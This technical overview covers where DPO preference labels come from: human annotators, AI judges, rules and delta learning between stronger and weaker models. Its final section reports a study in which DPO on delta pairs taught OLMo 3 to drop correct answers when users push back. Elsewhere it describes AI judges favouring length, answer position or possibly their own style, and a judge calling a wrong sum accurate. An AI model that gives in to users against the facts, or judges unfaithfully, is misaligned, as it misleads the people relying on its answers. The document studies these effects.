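Stiennon and colleagues trained every labeler, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the results. They asked labelers to judge how faithfully a summary would convey the post to someone who could read only the summary. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues took this care because the labelers in earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues had rewarded summaries that Ziegler's team thought fairly poor.

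Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. Early on, about 20 workers supplied some 80% of the data, and the researchers selected workers for their writing rather than their judgement. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time. Workers were told that "lying isn't helpful" but were not expected to check facts, and they often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work.

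One of the comparisons asks what 7 plus 2 is, and the response marked as chosen is "11". DPO cannot detect that such a label is wrong. The example comes from a test in which Rafailov and colleagues compared their own model's responses with the dataset's chosen ones. Their model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred "11" and called it accurate.

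The instructions given to labellers can matter more than who the labellers are. For half of Anthropic's project, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful of its two replies. Reward models trained mainly on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on the harmlessness ones, and the reverse was also true. Running DPO on only one half of the data would probably produce a similarly one-sided model.

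### HelpSteer3-Preference

Newer human datasets are more elaborate. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of 40,476 samples labelled by more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. About 18,600 samples cover general requests, 8,900 programming, 8,100 languages other than English, and 4,900 science and mathematics. Annotators needed a relevant degree to label science samples and work experience as software engineers to label programming samples. Three to five people judged each sample independently, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, and gave a short reason. They could search the internet but not use language models. Other datasets of the period were labelled by language models instead, including UltraFeedback, which was labelled by GPT-4.

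The guidelines run to several pages, and each rule affects every model later trained on the data. Annotators had to skip prompts asking for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset contains no preferences about how a model should give it. They also had to mark a response as outdated if it missed events up to July 2024. The example in the guidelines is an answer that credits Spain with three European football championships, which became wrong that month when Spain won a fourth. A label made under that rule stays the same even if later events make it out of date.

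For programming, annotators also had to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the programming samples alone. On the coding part of JudgeBench, a benchmark that measures only correctness, it picked the better answer just 54.8% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. They suspect the guidelines are the reason. Programmers do care about comments, so the annotators weren't wrong, but they were judging more than correctness.

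The developers used HelpSteer3-Preference to train reward models, not to run DPO. The best of these scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best earlier results. The developers then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against these reward models with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. The model's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts where an AI judges the responses, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

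The data could be used for DPO, which needs only a prompt, two responses and a label. The developers chose not to use DPO because it had done worse than two reinforcement learning methods in an experiment with the previous dataset. In that experiment, reported in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with DPO on up to 6,766 human-labelled pairs. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 38.1% to 40.4%. Its Arena Hard score fell from 55.7 to 52.8, a drop within the margins of error.

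The researchers also used the strength of each preference, which the standard loss leaves out. They multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly annotators had said they preferred one response. This "Scaled DPO" had the best results of their three DPO variants on two of the three benchmarks, but the gains were small. It scored 41.0% on AlpacaEval 2, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Bai and colleagues had also recorded the strength of preferences, but they used it only to drop the weakest ones and counted the rest equally.

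### Disagreement between annotators

Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, and the weighted version penalises large differences more than small ones. The developers calculated the figure after removing much of the disagreement, so the full set of judgements was further from unanimous than 0.89 suggests. For each sample they kept the three judgements closest to one another, and they discarded the sample if those three lay more than two points apart.

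HelpSteer2-Preference used the same filtering steps and reported kappa at each stage. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgements. It rose to 0.843 after the closest three judgements were kept and samples where those three were far apart were discarded, then to 0.878 after samples whose average rounded to zero were removed. Suppose four people rate a pair −2, 1, 1 and 2, where positive numbers favour the second response. The software drops the −2, averages the others to 1.33 and rounds to 1. The pair enters training with the second response as chosen and no record that one person clearly preferred the first.

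This is sensible if the outlier made a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how often that happens. They obtained the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including some that the developers had filtered out before release. People's preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

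The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by the cause of the disagreement, allowing several causes for one pair. The most common was length, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. For example, one person wanted six considerations for choosing between a gold and a silver necklace, and another wanted two sentences. Formatting and vague prompts were each a factor in at least a fifth of cases in both datasets. Errors in the responses, which one annotator might miss or forgive, were a factor in only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. Most of the disagreement was therefore about taste, and removing it means treating the majority's taste as fact.

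Reward models trained on such data reproduce its false certainty. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's averaged helpfulness scores, which are based on a five-level scale. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two responses when annotators agreed on which was better, and 1.34 points when they were split, with clear preferences on both sides. Bradley-Terry reward models had the same fault, even when trained on every individual judgement instead of the majority's.

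DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry model, so it probably has the same problem, although Zhang and colleagues did not test it. If annotators split three to one on a pair and the dataset includes all four votes, training settles at a reward margin of about 1.1. If the dataset records only the majority's choice, training keeps increasing the margin, as it would after a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues' solution is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response. Standard DPO can't use this directly because its implicit reward for each response is a single number.

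### Responses from a different model

The models that wrote the responses are also fixed. DPO and reinforcement learning share an objective that averages over responses the policy itself would write, but DPO's loss averages over the responses in the dataset. This difference is not obvious from DPO's derivation. It would not matter with unlimited data covering every possible response, but it matters a good deal when each prompt has only two responses and the policy would never have written either.

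A policy's main fault may be that it pads its answers, while the responses in its training dataset came from older models that were brief but often wrong. The pairs reward correct answers over incorrect ones, which the policy may already handle well, and contain no padded answers for labellers to reject. Training will still change how the policy writes, because the same weights produce all its responses, but the labels provide no feedback on padding.

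Rafailov and colleagues knew of the mismatch and addressed it in the dialogue experiment by first fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses. This was reasonable for Pythia-2.8B, a small model that had not been trained as an assistant. The same step could harm a much stronger model, which would learn to imitate text worse than its own. For example, when a user in the Anthropic data asks for help with an essay on the civil rights movement, the assistant begins the chosen reply by expressing doubt that it can write one.

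There is some evidence that old comparisons are a poor guide for newer models, though it comes from reward models. Wang and colleagues report that reward models built from Llama-3-70B and trained on Anthropic's data scored no more than 60% on the part of the RewardBench benchmark that tests choosing between a good response and a very good one, while those trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The cause of the gap is unclear, because the Anthropic data has noisier labels as well as weaker responses.

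HelpSteer3-Preference reduces its dependence on any one model by using responses from 17, ranging from Gemma with 2 billion parameters to Nemotron 4 with 340 billion. Each pair contains responses from two different models, and none came from a Llama model. When the developers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, their reward model therefore scored responses from a model that was absent from the preference data, but Llama was training on its own responses. If they had run DPO on the pairs instead, it would have trained only on responses from other models.

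The direct remedy is to have people label the current model's outputs, as Meta did over several rounds for Llama 3. Collecting new labels is expensive. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' time to build their training set, which Rafailov and colleagues could then download.

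## Labels from AI judges, and how DPO relates to RLAIF

A cheaper way to get labels is to have a language model judge which response is better. Developers did this before DPO existed and called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The name describes both the source of the labels and the algorithm that learns from them, so it is unclear whether DPO can count as RLAIF.

### Constitutional AI

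The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

In the first stage, a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The same model then criticises its answer in light of a principle and rewrites it, four times over. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on these revisions gives the starting policy for the second stage, which works as follows:

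1. The starting policy writes two responses to each harmful prompt.
2. Another model, the feedback model, reads the conversation, both responses and a randomly chosen principle. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The software takes the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the answers "(A)" and "(B)" and rescales them to add up to 1. These probabilities are the label.
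4. The developers fit a reward model to the labels and train the policy against it, as in RLHF.

Even this first case of RLAIF combined AI and human feedback, training the reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

When crowdworkers compared the finished models, they judged those trained with AI labels less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained with human labels only. The test somewhat favoured the AI labels, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer responses that explained an objection over evasive ones. The human labels were collected before workers had this instruction, when they often rewarded evasion. After too much training, the models with AI labels also added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

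Probability labels worked much better than plain verdicts. When the feedback model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the developers got better results by forcing them to between 40% and 60%. Standard DPO would discard these probabilities, but a modified loss could use them to weight the two possible orders. With this loss and a 60% label, training would stop widening the margin at about 0.41.

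### Lee and colleagues' comparison with human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested AI labels directly against human ones. They used OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, the same two sources of human comparisons as in the first DPO experiments. Google's PaLM 2 Large model labelled the stored pairs again. The researchers then fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to the AI labels, and trained a much smaller PaLM 2 policy against each with reinforcement learning. People judged the results:

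| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the supervised model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (supervised model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant, but the difference in harmlessness was. That difference may reflect the human labels as much as the AI ones, since Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful.

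A large judge may pass some of its own ability on to a small policy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a judge of the same size as the policy. This judge agreed with the human labels 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one, but people still preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time. This suggests that a judge can be useful even if it often disagrees with the human labels.

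The researchers estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents, at 2023 prices. Adding AI labels to the human ones did not improve on human labels alone.

None of these experiments used DPO. AI labels would probably work with DPO too, although standard DPO would have to train on the judge's choice of the better response, while the reward models in this study trained on the probabilities the judge assigned to each choice.

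### Label source and training algorithm

RLAIF specifies where the preference labels come from and DPO specifies how labels change the model's weights, so a developer can use DPO with AI labels. One dataset of AI labels has been used both with and without DPO. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score responses from many models, fitted a reward model to the scores and trained a policy against it with PPO. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned the same scores into preference pairs and ran DPO on them.

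| | Reward model and reinforcement learning | Direct loss, such as DPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Human labels** | InstructGPT | The first DPO experiments on summaries and dialogue |
| **AI labels** | Lee and colleagues; Cui and colleagues | Tunstall and colleagues |

Whether the bottom right cell counts as RLAIF depends on how strictly one defines "reinforcement learning". In the usual sense, the policy writes responses during training and receives rewards for them. In standard DPO, the policy does neither. Two overviews follow this usage. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that Constitutional AI changes the source of supervision and typically keeps PPO, while DPO changes the optimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats RLAIF and DPO as separate departures from RLHF with PPO.

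Other authors use the terms more loosely. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) says the key difference between RLHF and RLAIF is the source of the feedback, though its definition still involves reinforcement learning. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) extends the "AI" in RLAIF to symbolic verifiers, which are programs that check an output against formal rules. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, call DPO a "widely used offline RL method", and anyone who accepts that description could reasonably call DPO on AI labels a form of RLAIF. Tunstall and colleagues avoided the term and wrote of "AI Feedback" and "distilled direct preference optimization". "DPO on AI labels" is the plainest description because it names both the algorithm and the source of the labels.

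### Zephyr and UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts. For each one, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected a response from each, 255,864 in all. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the scores consistent, they wrote out what each score meant, showed GPT-4 all four responses to a prompt together and required a reason for every score.

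Tunstall and colleagues averaged the four scores and used the response with the highest average as the chosen one. They picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always taking the worst would have made the pairs less varied and too easy. Their policy was Mistral 7B, first fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nobody labelled anything by hand, and training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

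The result, Zephyr-7B, scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval the larger model was slightly ahead, with 92.7% against 90.6%. However, GPT-4, which had supplied Zephyr's labels, also graded both benchmarks. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models in mathematics and coding, and its developers did not address safety.

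Some of the labels were also close to arbitrary. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that GPT-4 sometimes gave the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback the same score. Standard DPO treats these tied pairs like any others.

### The Tülu 3 preference data

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, enlarged and updated the UltraFeedback recipe for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Newer models, including their own supervised model for some prompts, wrote the responses, and GPT-4o scored them on the same four qualities. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 pairs with length-normalised DPO.

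GPT-4o's scores determined which response was preferred in about 251,500 of these pairs. For the other 19,890, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, such as a length limit. A response to the rewritten prompt then served as the rejected response to the original, because it no longer met every constraint.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's labels at about $10,000, or roughly 4 cents per judged pair. Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label on two short summaries costs 67 cents, and at that price the same number of pairs would have cost nearly $170,000. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also reports that the 8-billion-parameter model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 after supervised fine-tuning to 63.0 after DPO on this data. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.2 to 32.8, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose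 from 31.2 to 42.6.

The choice of AI judge made little difference. Lambert and colleagues had five models label responses to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ran DPO on each set of labels. The average benchmark score was 57.3 with GPT-4o as judge and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B, the lowest of the five.

Enlarging a dataset with cheap AI labels doesn't always improve the model. When the developers expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing up more of the existing responses, performance stayed about the same. Adding pairs with new prompts did help. The final dataset gave better results than UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the 70-billion-parameter one. It also gave better results than the human-labelled HelpSteer2, but the datasets differ in size, prompts and responses, so that result doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels were better than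 people's.

### Two cases from 2026

OffSeeker is an 8-billion-parameter research agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid training it with reinforcement learning because every practice attempt incurs search fees. In their trial, 50 training steps with GRPO cost about $350 in fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

Before DPO began, they had the supervised version of the agent attempt each task several times, and an AI evaluator scored all the attempts for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, giving four pairs per task. They kept a pair only if the chosen attempt had a strictly higher score, which rules out ties like those in UltraFeedback. This left about 21,000 pairs.

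DPO improved the agent's scores on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of searching in Chinese, its score rose from 24.2 to 26.6. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, scored 31.8 on that test but did worse than OffSeeker on three of the other five benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues list their own search fees for training as zero. This is correct for the DPO run itself, but the agent must have used the search tools when it produced the attempts.

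Thomson, a family of models for legal, tax and news work, combines several sources of labels. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, adapted open-weight models from the Qwen family, using DPO first to change their values and later to build skills. Their report of August 2026 describes these kinds of pairs, among others:

| Purpose of the pairs | What decided which response was chosen |
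|---|---|
| Values, first set | A human expert corrected or rewrote the model's response, and the new version became the chosen one |
| Values, second set | Three open models rewrote the response to fit a written constitution, and an AI judge threw out poor rewrites |
| Retaining general skills | An AI judge compared responses two at a time, and the one with the most wins became the chosen one |
| Using expert documents | An AI judge compared responses while reading the document behind the question |
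| Summarising sources and writing reports | An AI judge checked each claim against the sources and gave a factuality score |

Fixed rules ordered some of the other pairs. A person decided which response was better only in the first row, where the expert wrote the better response. The developers call the training on the first two sets "Constitutional DPO". It resembles Constitutional AI without the reinforcement learning, except that the judge only filters the rewrites rather than choosing between two responses.

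In one pair, a factuality judge scored two summaries of an English court document about lay helpers for people without a lawyer. It gave 0.94 to the chosen summary and 0.71 to the rejected one, which states that a court may let such a helper speak in "exceptional circumstances", a condition that the document does not contain. The developers discarded pairs whose scores were less than 0.10 apart, because gaps that small could come from variation in the judge.

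### The human part in AI labels

People write the instructions that an AI judge follows. Bai and colleagues admit they chose their 16 principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and recommend that a wider group redevelop them. Small changes in the instructions can alter many labels. When Lee and colleagues gave PaLM 2 Large detailed guidance on judging summaries, its agreement with human labels rose from 76.1% to 77.4%. Adding eight worked examples to the same guidance lowered agreement to 69.8%.

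Human labels have often shaped the judge as well. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF, and when Anthropic had its feedback model reason step by step, it used a model trained for helpfulness on human comparisons. A policy trained on such a judge's labels learns indirectly from people who never saw the prompts or responses in its dataset. The PaLM 2 judges in Lee's experiments, by contrast, had been trained to follow instructions but had no previous reinforcement learning.

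Some developers present AI labels as a practical but limited substitute for human labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which trains both reward models and DPO policies on an AI judge's labels, says it uses them to cut costs and make large comparisons possible, not to fully replace human judgement. Lee and colleagues argue that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment. The Thomson developers used AI judges for legal work, but they often gave the judge an expert's document to check against.

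### Agreement with people and judge bias

AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, although the figures vary with the task. In tests by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 made the same choice as an individual human labeller 59.7% of the time and as the majority 68.6% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 Large, with the best prompt for each task, matched 78.0% of human labels on summaries, 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness. The summary figure is higher than the 73% to 77% agreement among people on the same dataset, but Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, which are presumably easier.

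A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted human choices in four datasets 66.8% of the time on average. Adding human comparisons to its training data raised this to 71.0%. Almost all of the gain came on the three datasets that had supplied those comparisons. On the fourth, WebGPT, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The model seems to have learned from the human labels what those particular labellers liked, but little about what people like in general.

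Agreement rates don't measure whether a judge's errors form a pattern, which matters a good deal for DPO. Suppose a judge gets 20% of its labels wrong. If the errors are random, the better kind of response is still preferred four times out of five, and DPO learns to favour it. If the errors are all cases where the judge preferred a long, poor answer to a short, good one, the policy learns to pad its answers. Using more labels from the same judge averages out random errors but reinforces systematic ones.

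A preference for longer responses is the best-known bias of this sort, and people share it. In Lee's experiments, summaries from the supervised model averaged 132 characters. Training on human labels raised the average to 161, and training on AI labels raised it only slightly more, to 164. Lambert and colleagues chose length-normalised DPO partly because both human and AI preferences tend to favour longer responses.

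An AI judge's choice can also depend on the order in which it sees the options. Lee and colleagues showed judges each pair of summaries twice, in opposite orders. The largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, which means it preferred a different summary when the order changed. The smallest did so in 56% of cases, nearly always choosing whichever summary came second. The researchers therefore averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders, which doubles the number of queries but cancels a constant preference for one position.

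A judge may also favour text like its own. To guard against this, the Thomson developers let no model from the judge's family write responses for the general-skills pairs. They present this as a precaution, not as a response to a measured effect. UltraFeedback has no such safeguard, and GPT-4 scored responses from 17 models that included GPT-4 itself. If GPT-4 did favour its own style, every model trained on those pairs with DPO has learned some of that preference, and a benchmark with GPT-4 as judge would count it as an improvement.

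## Pairs ordered by a rule, with no judge

DPO requires a label showing which response in a pair is better, but it doesn't use the reason for that label. Developers can therefore assign labels by a rule, without a person or AI judge comparing the responses. Some rules check the content, such as whether a solution reaches the right answer. Delta learning ignores the content and takes every chosen response from a stronger model and every rejected one from a weaker model. Pairs like these are the hardest to describe as human feedback.

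### Correct answers over incorrect ones

Mathematics problems often have a known answer. Developers sample several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Any correct solution can then serve as the chosen response and any incorrect one as the rejected response. Lanchantin and colleagues made their mathematics pairs this way, from the policy's own solutions.

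*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the correctness of answers matters. Nemotron-4B wrote solutions to 3,500 problems, and the larger Nemotron-8B was trained with DPO on four sets of pairs. The sets preferred correct over incorrect solutions, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. Before training, the 8B model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics benchmarks. Correct over incorrect gave the best result, 73.0%, and incorrect over incorrect gave the worst, 71.9%. Even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones helped a little.

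Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. This doesn't easily explain why reversed labels would help, since incorrect solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average. The gains are only one or two points, and some of the improvement may come from running DPO on mathematics solutions, regardless of which ones are labeled as preferred.

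Answer checkers also fail to order most pairs when the problems are hard. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) paired responses from a larger and a smaller model of the same family and compared both with reference answers. An exact match separated only 17.6% to 23.6% of the pairs. In most of the rest, both responses were wrong. A rule that prefers the larger model's response can label every pair, but its accuracy depends on the task. Among the pairs that exact match separated, the larger model had the correct answer in 84.5% to 89.1% of those from agent tasks and only about 66% of those from reasoning tasks.

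### Delta learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that such a rule can work even when both models are weak. They argue that a model can improve by training on pairs in which neither response is better than what it already writes, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses would make the model worse, because it would learn to imitate them.

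Their simplest experiment defined quality as the number of sections with bold headings, which a program can count. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in several ways and counted the sections in its responses to new prompts:

| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
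| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

After DPO on pairs that ranked three sections above two, the model turned almost every word into a heading. The pairs ranked more sections higher but set no limit on the number. People labelling the same pairs and always preferring three sections to two would have produced the same dataset and the same result, although hardly anyone would want 81 headings.

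Geng and colleagues then tried the rule on general quality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The 8B model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels. The changes are small but in the predicted directions.

The large-scale test gave a much bigger gain. The researchers used Tülu 3's supervised model and prompts, but replaced the original responses, which came from much stronger models and were scored by GPT-4o, with responses from two small models. They always marked Qwen 2.5 3B's response as preferred over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored 57.5. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised the average to 59.3,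 although the 1.5B model scored only 45.8.

The researchers had GPT-4o relabel the 3B and 1.5B pairs to test whether a judge would improve on the size rule. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of the pairs. DPO on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the rule, so using a judge brought no overall benefit in this experiment.

The choice of models matters more. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and used GPT-4o to measure the average gap in quality on a five-point scale. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made the model worse than before DPO. Both used chosen responses from the 72B model and rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, as in likelihood displacement. The researchers suspect this does more harm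 when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good responses less likely.

### Why two weak models can improve a stronger one

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each input is a list of d random numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. A model is a direction θ in that space, and it outputs yes if the input lies on the side θ points towards. An unknown direction θ* determines the correct answers. A model's error rate is its angle from θ* divided by 180°, so a model with 80% accuracy is 36° from θ*.

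Now suppose this model is a student with two weaker teachers, which are right 70% and 60% of the time. Both teachers label each input, and training makes the student prefer the stronger teacher's label. The loss is simpler than DPO's: it is the log-probability of the rejected label minus that of the chosen one, with no reference model. When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student doesn't change. When they disagree, the student moves towards the stronger teacher's answer. Averaged over all inputs, the update points in the direction

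θ_chosen − θ_rejected, with both teachers' directions scaled to length 1

The teachers are 54° and 72° away from θ*, so the update's component along θ* is cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. This component is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, so the update still points towards θ* here, even though imitating either teacher would make the student worse.

The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. These harm the student when they line up with errors it already makes, but two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. With the accuracies above and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student.

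Training also has to stop in time, because each step adds more of the same difference, including its errors, and the total eventually outweighs what the student knew at the start. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, training indefinitely in this example would leave the student with about 57% accuracy, worse than either teacher.

The proof depends on the teachers' errors being mostly unrelated to the student's, which is doubtful for language models trained on similar text. It also compares models only by accuracy, although real models differ in many other ways, such as tone, length and willingness to contradict a user.

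### The OLMo 3 preference data

The OLMo 3 developers adopted delta learning for a full-scale release. According to *Olmo 3*, they used preference tuning mainly to improve capabilities rather than to match human values. Further supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B had made their supervised reasoning model worse. They made some use of those responses by pairing them with much poorer ones from Qwen3-0.6B.

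OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace, was trained on about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of these, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 were synthetic conversations with several turns. For the judged pairs, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and using newer models in the pool was not enough to improve performance, and sometimes hurt it.

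After DPO, the Instruct model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 65.1 to 79.6 and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 21.8 to 43.3, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 20.0 to 18.8. These figures don't show how much the delta pairs contributed, because the DPO stage also used judged pairs. The 7B Think model, which writes out its reasoning, trained on delta pairs alone. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 67.8 to 75.1, and its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 57.6 to 62.7. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9.

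### Sycophancy from pairs that look harmless

The delta pairs also taught the Instruct model to back down when users challenged correct answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, a simulated user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The sycophantic agreement rate is the percentage of cases in which the model switched to an incorrect answer.

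The supervised model did so 12% of the time, and the DPO model 32%. The reinforcement learning that followed barely changed the rate. When Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with only the delta pairs, the rate reached 35%. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of the original increase. Reversing the delta pairs, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

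A similar test on Tülu 3 also suggested that the delta pairs increased sycophancy. Tülu 3's original DPO stage, which used pairs judged by GPT-4o, had slightly reduced sycophancy. When the researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the sycophancy rate more than doubled.

The chosen responses did not give in to users more often than the rejected ones, which would have been the obvious explanation. Only 4% of the OLMo 3 pairs had more than one turn. A text search found 11 pairs in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the pairs one by one would have had little reason to object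 to them.

Blank and colleagues instead trace the effect to the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B on the same test. The form of DPO's loss suggests how this difference could reach the student. Suppose model C wrote one response in a pair and model R the other, but nobody knows which wrote which. By Bayes' rule, the probability that C wrote A and R wrote B is

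P(C wrote A) = σ(log[p_C(A) / p_R(A)] − log[p_C(B) / p_R(B)])

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each model gives a response. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with log(p_C/p_R) in place of the reward. In delta learning C's response is always the chosen one, so the reward that best explains the labels is a measure of how much more typical a response is of C than of R. "Preferred" here means "more likely to have come from the larger model".

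In standard DPO, the best policy for that reward multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by (p_C/p_R)^(1/β). Anything C does more often than R becomes more likely, whether or not it relates to quality. Blank and colleagues approximate the reward for giving in as the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates, which is log 22.5, or about 3.1. It would be zero if the two models were equally sycophantic.

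They tested this by training 15 students on responses from different pairs of Qwen, OLMo and Llama models. The log-ratio of the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. However, larger models were often more sycophantic, so pairs with a high log-ratio probably also tended to have a large gap in ability, and the correlation can't fully separate the two. The formula also doesn't explain why a student that almost never saw a user push back would learn how the larger model responds to it. Ordinary responses must carry traces of the same tendency for that to happen.

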